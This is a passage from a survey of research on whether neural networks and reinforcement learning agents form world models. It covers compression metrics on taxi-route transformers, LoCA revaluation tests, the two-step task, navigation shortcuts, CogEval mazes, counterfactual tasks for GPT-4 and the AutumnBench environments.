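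The random-walk set was also by far the largest, and its model was larger than the one for shortest paths, so its better results might come from size rather than variety. The noisy set helps to check this, because its model also had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on more data. That model made five passes through 1.7 billion tokens, the individual items of the sequences, for a total of 8.4 billion. The random-walk model made one pass through 4.7 billion. Yet the noisy model scored only 0.05 on compression, while the random-walk model scored 0.50. Neither more data of the same purposeful kind nor 50 different traffic patterns helped.

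Varied training data does not guarantee success, however. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on diverse datasets and with several training methods, then used an adversary that picks legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. They found low soundness in all of the models. Training on random walks also makes a model less useful for directions, because it learns to produce wandering routes like those in its training data.

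### Changing what the model has to predict

Other researchers have kept the taxi data and changed the training task instead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, by Jayden Teoh and colleagues at Microsoft Research, adds a second task to next-move prediction. Let hₜ be the activations in the model's final layer after move t. A small extra network receives hₜ and the next move, xₜ₊₁, and predicts hₜ₊₁. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. After training, the transformer works without the extra network.

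The method is meant to make hₜ a summary of the history. If hₜ fixes the probabilities of the next move, and hₜ together with that move fixes hₜ₊₁, then repeating the two steps gives the probabilities of every continuation from hₜ alone. So hₜ must contain everything in the history that matters for the future. But it can also contain more than that, because a network could satisfy both conditions and still have different activations for two histories that end in the same state. Experiments are needed to tell whether the method improves compression in practice.

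Teoh and colleagues compared four training methods on the random-walk data. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict each of the next several moves separately, while joint multi-token prediction trains it to predict each move given the ones before it. Both methods, and next-latent prediction, used a horizon of eight steps in this experiment.

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
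|---|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction has the best compression score, but multi-token prediction does equally well on detours without improving compression over the standard method. Joint multi-token prediction has half the standard method's compression score but does slightly better on detours. In the original taxi experiment, which compared only three models, the model with the best compression score was also the most robust to detours, and Vafa and colleagues took this agreement as support for their metrics. The four models here suggest that a better compression score does not always mean greater robustness to detours.

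The standard model's compression score of 0.65 is also higher than the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported, but most of the difference seems to come from an easier test. Teoh and colleagues limited the test to destinations at most 50 moves away, so that failures would reflect the model's map and not its ability to plan long trips. They also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and used a narrower network with 88 million parameters. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released models, the standard one scored 0.523, almost the same as the original random-walk model. Next-latent prediction raised this to 0.556, about half the gain in the first comparison. With adversarial detours at 75 percent, the two methods completed 77.5 and 78.5 percent of trips, compared with 63 percent for the original model, so the new training set-up appears to help with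 detours with either method.

Training a model to predict several moves ahead can also make illegal moves more plausible to it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using a very small model and two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which neither route contains. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that A leads to E in two steps gave D some credit as the step between them. The same training pressure pulls together histories with a shared future.

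Their remedy penalizes the model when the activations it predicts for a later step differ from its actual activations there. On the shortest-path taxi data, the version that predicted eight moves ahead raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid trips with detours at 1 percent of moves from 0.692 to 0.733. But distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Switching the training data from shortest paths to random walks raised compression from 0.10 to 0.50, far more than any of these changes in training method.

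### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also used logic puzzles to test language models that were current in 2024. The puzzles have three people, A, B and C, and three seats in a row. Statements such as "A is sitting in seat 2" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible, and a new statement is legal if at least one arrangement remains possible after it.

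Different statements can lead to the same state. "A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, BAC and CAB. So does "B is two seats away from C," because B and C must occupy the ends. After either statement, a model that tracks the state should accept "C is sitting in seat 1" and reject "B is sitting in seat 2."

The researchers could not read these models' probabilities, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason step by step before answering. A compression pair failed if the model judged any of five further statements possible after one history but not the other. Task accuracy in the table is the share of puzzles the model solved when the statements fixed every seat.

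| Model | Task accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but passed only 21 percent of the compression pairs. The larger Qwen model had the highest compression score, 53 percent. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40 percent, which conflicts with this figure from their own results.) A pair passes only if the verdicts agree on all five questions, so the scores are lower than the rates of agreement on single questions. If agreement on each question were independent of the others, a score of 21 percent would correspond to agreement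 on about 73 percent of single questions, and 53 percent to about 88 percent. Those rates are still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts the compression and distinction tests to a network's neurons, and finds that transformers that write out intermediate steps pass both on simpler state-tracking problems.

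The seating results are now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved greatly since 2024. A puzzle with three seats would probably be too easy for models from 2025 or 2026, though there appears to be no published repeat of the test on them. Longer problems are still difficult. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), a language model receives the starting state of a simple world and a list of events, and must give the complete state that results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, got the whole state right 95 percent of the time after one event and 13 percent of the time after 64. All six models in the comparison could reproduce the starting state almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in following the changes. The benchmark measures accuracy, not consistency, so a model could fail it while giving the same wrong answer for every history that leads to the same state.

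## Changed goals, rewards and routes in reinforcement learning agents

The detour test forces a model off its route without changing the map or the destination. With a reinforcement learning agent, a researcher can also change the environment, for example by moving a reward or making a familiar action lead somewhere new. In a revaluation test, as in the lever experiments with rats, the agent experiences only this local change before the researcher checks its other choices.

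### What each kind of memory can update

Suppose an agent starts at a junction. Going left leads through room A to X, where the reward is 10. Going right leads through room B to Y, where the reward is 1. After some practice, any competent learner goes left, but different learners do so for different reasons.

A cached-value learner has stored a value of 10 for left and 1 for right. A learner with a transition model chains together single steps, such as "left leads to room A" and "room A leads to X."

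A successor representation lies between the two. It stores a prediction of which states will follow each choice, and keeps a separate record of the reward in each state. Let M(a, s) be the expected number of future visits to state s after choice a, with later visits usually counting for less. If R(s) is the reward in state s, the value of the choice is

Q(a) = Σₛ M(a, s) R(s).

If we ignore the discount for later visits, M(left, X) is 1 and M(left, Y) is 0, so left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10.

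The researcher then swaps the rewards and puts the agent in each room in turn. The agent walks on to the end, so it sees the new rewards but never revisits the junction. The cached-value learner updates its values to 1 for room A and 10 for room B, but its value for going left stays at 10 because the learning rule changes that value only when the agent goes left. The successor learner records the new rewards, and the same sum now gives 1 for left and 10 for right, so it switches to the right. The learner with a transition model also switches.

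In a second test, the rewards stay the same but the rooms swap exits, so that room A leads to Y and room B leads to X. The agent again sees this change only from inside the rooms. The learner with a transition model replaces two links and goes right. The successor learner corrects its predictions for the rooms, but it updates M(left, X) only when it goes left from the junction again, so M(left, X) is still 1 and it keeps going left.

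| Learner | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the exits swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right | left (wrong) |
| Transition model | right | right |

These predictions assume that the learners do nothing between the change and the test. Many agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and keep learning from them. If a cached-value learner replays the old step from the junction to room A after learning that the room is now worth 1, its estimate for going left falls, and the learner can pass both tests. Whether such a buffer is a world model is partly a matter of definition. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) calls it a "non-parametric" model because it supplies accurate transitions from the agent's past.

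### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned revaluation into a test for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and nothing else earns anything. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside this zone cannot get out. The test has three phases:

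- **Phase 1.** The agent trains in the whole environment until its learning has settled. From almost everywhere, the best policy is to head for T1.
- **Phase 2.** The reward at T1 drops to 1. Every episode now starts inside the one-way zone, so the agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
- **Phase 3.** The agent trains in the whole environment with the new reward. The researchers regularly pause training, start the agent about midway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

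The LoCA regret is Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)Δ, where fᵢ is the share of successful attempts at evaluation i and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that fails completely for 2,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 2,000. An ideal planner has a regret of zero because it heads for T2 as soon as Phase 3 begins.

A simple successor representation passes the reward test at the junction but would probably fail here, even though only a reward changes. It predicts future visits as if the agent still behaved as it did in Phase 1, when nearly every path ended at T1. It therefore predicts almost no visits to T2, and T1 still looks better with a reward of 1.

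Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a 25-by-4 grid. They compared agents that learn cached values with an agent that plans using a stored table of transitions and rewards. They also ran each method without the first two phases to measure ordinary learning speed.

| Method | Regret without Phases 1 and 2 | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Transition table with full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
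| The same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 78,790 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information that makes the state space five times larger | 32,980 | 0 |
| Sarsa(λ), a cached-value method | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, another cached-value method | 68,250 | 39,520 |

The planner given irrelevant information and Sarsa(λ) learn the task at about the same speed, so measuring learning speed alone would not distinguish them, but LoCA separates them completely.

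The researchers then tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned neural network model and had mastered Go, chess and Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero's LoCA regret was 2,240 with the best settings and as high as 6,120 with others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a cached-value method. MuZero therefore adapted faster, but it needed retraining that an ideal planner would not. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, could not solve the task, so it received no score.

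### The revised test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, question whether the size of the regret is informative. In Phase 3 the agent can explore everywhere, so most reinforcement learning methods can adapt, with or without a model. Better exploration or a better input representation can also speed up the retraining. MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) is therefore weak evidence that MuZero was using its model.

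Their version measures the agent's average reward throughout Phases 1 and 2, in evaluation episodes that generally start from points across the whole environment. An agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best possible reward in both phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it fails in Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional check that the agent can learn the new task at all.

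Wan and colleagues show that an agent can fail this test even though it has a world model. They built three simple agents that each learn a table of transitions and rewards. All three did about equally well in Phase 1, but only one adapted in Phase 2. That agent updated the values of randomly chosen states, so what it learned about T1 changed values across the grid. A second agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so values outside the one-way zone stayed the same. The third predicted two steps ahead, so its predictions depended on its old habit of heading for T1.

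Average reward alone would have been misleading here. Sarsa(λ) scored higher in Phase 2 than the two agents that failed because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues believe that the second agent's problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a few steps ahead and then relies on stored values. The targets for updating those values come from old episodes, so outside the one-way zone they do not reflect the new reward.

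### Which deep agents adapted

PlaNet and DreamerV2 each learn a neural network model of their environment from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good actions at each step, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience generated by its model. Wan and colleagues tested both on Reacher, in which an agent moves a two-jointed arm to a target, and found that neither adapted.

The cause was how the agents trained their models. Both agents learn from a large replay buffer, and in Phase 2 it still contained many old experiences in which T1 gave a reward of 4. When the researchers did not clear the buffer, no run of either agent exceeded 80 percent of the best possible reward, even in Phase 3. When they emptied it at the start of Phase 2 and refilled it with random episodes, the agents learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. Neural networks are prone to this "catastrophic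 forgetting" when they train on a narrow range of experience.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by changing which experiences the agent discards. Once a neighborhood of similar states is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one from that neighborhood instead of the oldest one in the whole buffer. New experiences near T1 then replace the outdated ones there and leave the record of T2 intact.

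With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best possible reward in Phase 2 on Reacher. So did deep Dyna-Q, a simpler agent that uses a neural network model to update cached values, on Mountain Car and a small grid world. The change helped because DreamerV2 had mispredicted rewards with ordinary buffers. With a large one, it predicted about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1, and with a small one it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer did so at T2. The new buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 experiences at the end of training on Mountain Car, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

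Alver and colleagues made agents adapt faster by giving separate parts of the environment their own models, or their own reward predictors within one model. After the environment changes, the agent updates only the part that is out of date. This worked for deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer, including in versions with noisy rewards and slippery ground near T1. But the design suits the test unusually well, because the agent divides states by their rewards and in every run ended up with one part for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. The slippery ground also doesn't test transition learning separately, since the lower reward at T1 is already enough reason to switch to T2.

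These agents were built with a world model, so the experiments show what it takes to keep one up to date and use it. Reacher is also a short task, taking about 25 actions to reach a target. LoCA results for newer agents are hard to find. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly concludes that sampling uniformly from past experience can make both Dreamer's world model and its policy adapt more slowly after a sudden change.

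An agent could succeed in Phase 2 without an internal world model, although Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call this impossible. It could store one policy for reaching T1 and another for reaching T2, and follow whichever currently leads to more reward, without being able to predict the result of a single action. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an agent that stores policies this way, but training on many reward changes might.

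### The two-step task

The two-step task, which neuroscientists designed for people, contains a small revaluation in almost every trial, whereas LoCA changes the environment only once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people make 201 pairs of choices each. The first choice was between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to state a with 70 percent probability and to state b otherwise, and these probabilities were reversed for B. In each state, participants chose between two more symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of a payment.

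Rare transitions distinguish planners from habit learners. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in state b by chance, and wins money there. A simple habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A ended in a reward, while a planner becomes more likely to choose B because B leads to state b more often. If both states were worth 0.5 before and the win raises state b to 0.6, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

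How likely the habit learner is to repeat its first choice therefore depends only on whether it won. After a win, the planner is more likely to repeat its first choice if the transition was common and to switch if it was rare. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants. In the best-fitting combined model, the median weight was 61 percent on cached values and 39 percent on planning.

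An artificial agent can choose as a planner would even if no one builds a model into it. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes training a recurrent neural network on a modified two-step task. Such a network carries information from step to step in its activations. The training algorithm was model-free, but the network's choices followed the pattern that neuroscientists usually take as evidence of planning. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) built on this result in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They froze the network's weights after training, so it could adapt to new rewards only through its activations.

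The result is compatible with model-free training, because "model-free" describes only the rule that adjusted the weights. Training rewarded the network for coping with many episodes in which the rewards differed. A network can learn a second, faster learning procedure that way, which need not resemble the rule that trained it. According to *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), such an agent keeps an estimate of which version of the task it is facing. To update that estimate accurately, the agent must also model the task's transitions and rewards.

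### Habits that look like planning

The choices alone do not prove that the network had a transition model. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners that produce the planner's pattern without planning. Their task was simpler, with a single action in each second-step state, and each first-step action led to its usual second-step state 80 percent of the time. One second-step state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials.

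One of their learners treats the end of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. It learns four rules:

| Where the last trial ended | Rewarded? | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| State a | yes | A |
| State a | no | B |
| State b | yes | B |
| State b | no | A |

If this learner chooses A, lands in state b by a rare transition and wins, the third rule makes it choose B, as a planner would. Its choices match a planner's in the other cases too, but the rules contain no information about where A and B lead. The learner acquired the rules by model-free trial and error, because they earn rewards in this task.

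Another learner uses recent rewards to estimate which state is currently better, and has a fixed response to each estimate. Its behavior is even closer to a planner's. It tracks a hidden fact about the environment, which is part of what a world model needs, but it does not represent how its actions change the state.

Akam and colleagues also found that a plain habit learner could appear to plan on the simpler task. A learner that already prefers the better option is likely to repeat it whatever happens, and choosing that option makes some combinations of transition and reward more common than others. In the standard analysis, the resulting correlation looks like planning. Adding a term for whether the last choice was the better one removes this error, but the learner with four rules still appears to plan.

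Planning also helps little in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports no advantage either. In the simpler task, the planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 percent, but both of the more elaborate habits also beat the simple ones. An agent that trains for a long time therefore has an incentive to discover the elaborate habits. This is a serious problem for interpreting recurrent networks, which can train on far more trials than any person.

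A better test changes the transitions as well. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so that A starts to lead mostly to state b. A fixed rule such as "after a reward in state a, choose A" is then wrong about as often as it is right, whereas a planner can relearn the transitions and continue. A successor representation that updates slowly would pass the original task, where only the rewards change, but would do worse after a reversal. However, a network trained on many reversals could also learn rules for handling them, so its training history still affects what the test shows.

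### Shortcuts

Navigation tasks can show whether an agent is able to use a route it has never taken, which Tolman looked for in rats. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They first trained a recurrent network to track position from speed and turning. Some of its units came to respond at locations that form a regular grid, as grid cells in the brains of mammals do. They then made this network part of a reinforcement learning agent.

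One test used a simplified version of Tolman's sunburst maze. The agent learned to reach a goal while only one passage was open, and the researchers then opened others, some of which were more direct. The agent with grid-like units took the new shortcuts, while comparison agents without those units were much worse at using them. This suggests that the ability to use shortcuts depended on the grid-like units, not just on training in the maze.

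This does not show that the agent knew how the places in the maze were connected. An agent that can work out the direction and distance to its goal could pick the opening closest to the straight line there. The rule follower in the small street grid got around the barrier with a similar sense of direction and no map. A maze in which the most direct opening leads to a dead end the agent has already seen would better distinguish the two explanations.

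Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied agents that could sense only their own movement. Each agent received the position of a goal relative to its starting point and had to find a way there through an unfamiliar building. The agents succeeded about 95 percent of the time, often by bumping into walls and following them, which led to long excursions.

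To find out what an agent had remembered, the researchers copied its memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which they trained to make the same trip. The second agent took a shorter path that left out many of the excursions. Control agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, took less efficient paths. All the agents in the comparison knew where the goal was, so knowing its location can't explain the difference, and something in the copied memory must have helped.

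That memory could be a cleaned-up list of turns, so the researchers also had second agents travel from the goal back to the start. The copied memory helped there too. A list of turns would be of little use in reverse unless the agent could invert it, so the return trip is better evidence for spatial knowledge that serves more than one goal. However, the second agents were trained to use the copied memory, so their performance shows that it contained the information but doesn't show that the first agent would have used it in the same way.

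### Recovering transitions from an agent's choices

Success at enough different goals can reveal more than any single change of route. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine approximate transition probabilities for its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose without randomness, and for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. To estimate the probability p that an action leads from state s to state s′, a researcher gives the agent a choice between two goals that require different first moves. One goal is for the transition to happen at most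 k times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to happen more than k times. The first move shows which goal the agent pursues, and the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of p. If p is 0.7 and there are ten attempts, a perfect agent pursues "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The error of the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), or about 0.09 for p = 0.7, n = 50 and δ = 0.04.

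The proof applies to any architecture, even a huge lookup table, which would encode the transition probabilities without simulating anything. Richens and colleagues therefore say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. They also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

Real agents rarely meet the competence condition, but the method may still work when they fail at some goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered probabilities. Their average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanging environment, so an agent could meet its condition and still fail LoCA because it cannot update what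 it has learned.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that competence across all goals is unrealistic. They prove that no fixed δ below 1 can hold for goals of every length if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the present state and the goal. This is consistent with the original theorem, which sets a maximum length. They instead certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. An agent could then have a reliable model of the few steps that matter for a task and a poor model of everything else. But the certification algorithm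 takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so researchers must already know the part of the environment they are testing.

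## Altered tasks and unfamiliar environments for language models

A reinforcement learning agent has to encounter a moved reward to learn of the change, but researchers can describe such a change to a language model in text. For example, they can describe a maze in a prompt, change one door, and ask which way to go. These tests cost little and work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. But a model may fail because it misread the text, or pass because its training data included a similar puzzle.

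### Mazes in words

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, rewrote experiments on human planning as text prompts. One prompt describes a lobby and six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50. To earn the most, the model should enter room 2. Follow-up prompts then change something:

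| Change | What the model reads | Best first room |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Room 5 now holds 100 dollars, and room 6 still holds 50 | 1 |
| Transition | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 leads to room 5 | 1 |
| Shortcut | A new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads straight to room 6 | 7 |
| Detour | Rooms 7 and 8 form a new route to room 6, and the usual door to room 6 no longer opens | 7 |

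The first two changes are revaluations, with the lobby in place of the junction. Other puzzles used larger networks, such as 15 places in three dense clusters, or replaced the rooms with people or objects. Momennejad and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt from OpenAI's models at each of three levels of randomness, and one answer per prompt and level from the others. These are average scores for four of the models:

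| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Reward change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
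| Shortcut, with a prompt to reason step by step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The middling scores are hard to interpret. In the six-room puzzle, a model that guesses between rooms 1 and 2 is right half the time. A model could also pass both revaluations by switching rooms whenever the prompt describes a change, without working out where any door leads.

The dense networks give clearer evidence. Language models could list the individual links correctly, but they often failed to join them into a route. When GPT-4 was asked to find the shortest path to a place in the neighboring cluster, it failed all 30 attempts at the lowest randomness setting and at least 90 percent at the higher settings. Models invented links, took needlessly long routes or went in loops.

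Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the small puzzles were easier because the prompt spells out each route in full, so the model only has to edit one step of a route it has just read. In the large networks, it reads single links and must assemble the route itself. Their conclusion that the models do not understand the underlying structure goes further than the evidence, since a model that lists every link correctly has the transitions available to it. It may instead have trouble using them to plan, as did one agent that failed the revised LoCA test.

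No one appears to have published a rerun of CogEval on newer models, which would probably solve the six-room puzzles easily. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) reports a related test of 11 models. Each model was given two statements, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked about a relationship that neither statement mentions. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly in most of the 14 settings, which also included age comparisons and biological networks. They still answered correctly when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they were not relying on associations with particular names.

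These chains have only two links, so the result doesn't contradict GPT-4's failures in large networks. Qin and colleagues conclude from experiments on the activations that the models mostly store separate links and combine them when a question requires it. A model that works this way could store every link and still fail to find a long route.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that models already did well and changed the rules. They treat a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under a set of conditions, which for addition include the number base. The method of adding digits and carrying is the same in every base, but the answers can differ. For example, 27 + 38 is 65 in base 10 and 66 in base 9, where 7 + 8 makes one nine with six left over. A model that has learned the method should do about as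 well in both bases, while one that has memorized sums should do much worse in base 9.

A model might also do worse because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, a simpler question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt told it to think step by step:

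| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Two-digit addition, in base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| Two-digit addition, in base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Coordinates of objects, with east and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
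| Output of Python programs, with list positions counted from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |

The chess task is the closest to the tests on game models. GPT-4 read the first four moves of a game and judged whether they were legal. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 87.8 percent on ordinary chess, but barely better than chance when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, even though it could say where these pieces started. The pieces still moved as usual, so a model that tracked the board should have had little extra trouble. Much of GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary chess must have come from familiarity with the usual starting position.

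Familiarity also explains some other differences. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. Google's PaLM-2 placed objects more accurately with north and south swapped (95 percent) than with the usual directions (84 percent). Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software.

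However, the models had done more than memorize answers. They beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and the models that did best under the usual rules tended to do best under the altered ones. Providing 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. It could evidently carry out most of the procedure, so the score without examples understated its ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning and memorized habits can coexist in one model.

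Some altered tasks may also be harder for anyone. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician naming a note from a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much people's performance drops, though they suspect people could adapt given enough time. Other tasks may be too easy, because a model can translate them back into familiar terms. If a researcher replaces the dogs in a logic problem with headphones, the model can solve it by changing the headphones back to dogs.

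No one seems to have published a rerun of these tasks either, and current models are unlikely to struggle with two-digit sums in base 9. The closest later result on altered chess positions comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), which tested five models on counting the pieces in pictures of modified starting positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, each scored above 26 percent, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored below 10 percent. A model could fail this test because it expects the usual set of pieces or because it cannot see the board well. Poor vision is probably part of the reason, since the models also failed every question about the number of rows and columns in a Sudoku grid.

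### Learning the rules by acting

Both of these test suites state the rules in the prompt. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the player discover them. They call their procedure WorldTest, and the benchmark they built with it, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. The worlds include simple arcade games, growing plants and the strategy game Nim. In one, the player moves a probe while a bar at the top shows a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest hidden treasure. Clicking on a treasure reveals it.

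A test proceeds in four steps:

1. The player learns what type of question will follow, but none of the details.
2. The player explores for as long as it likes, without any goal or reward. It can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state.
3. When the player decides to move on, the tester turns the world into a new one that poses the question.
4. The player acts in the new world, and only its actions there affect the score.

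Warrier and colleagues write step 3 as a function τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H), where M is the original world and ξ gives the details of the question, such as which cells to hide. The function returns the altered world M′, a scoring rule R and the number of steps H. Since the player answers by acting, the tester does not need to know how the player represents the world, and people can take the same test.

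The 129 tasks are of three types. In the prediction task, the player watches a recording with parts of the grid hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. In the planning task, the player must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement and can no longer reset. In the change task, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player must report when this happens. A correct report scores 1 and a premature one scores 0. The penalty for a late report is mild. Under the scoring formula, a player who reports a change at step 40 when it happened at step 20 still scores 0.71.

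Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was close to the maximum and higher than every model's in every world and on all three types of question. Twenty people tried each task, while each model had a single attempt. The researchers used the 80th percentile of the 20 people's scores to represent someone who was making an effort, so the human score does not describe an average person. A planning task had a human score of 1 even if only five of the 20 people solved it.

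An agent can sometimes succeed without a world model. A program that pressed keys at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 40 percent of its planning runs, and it solved nine of the 43 planning tasks every time. It never solved 13 others, so those are better tests of whether a player has learned the rules.

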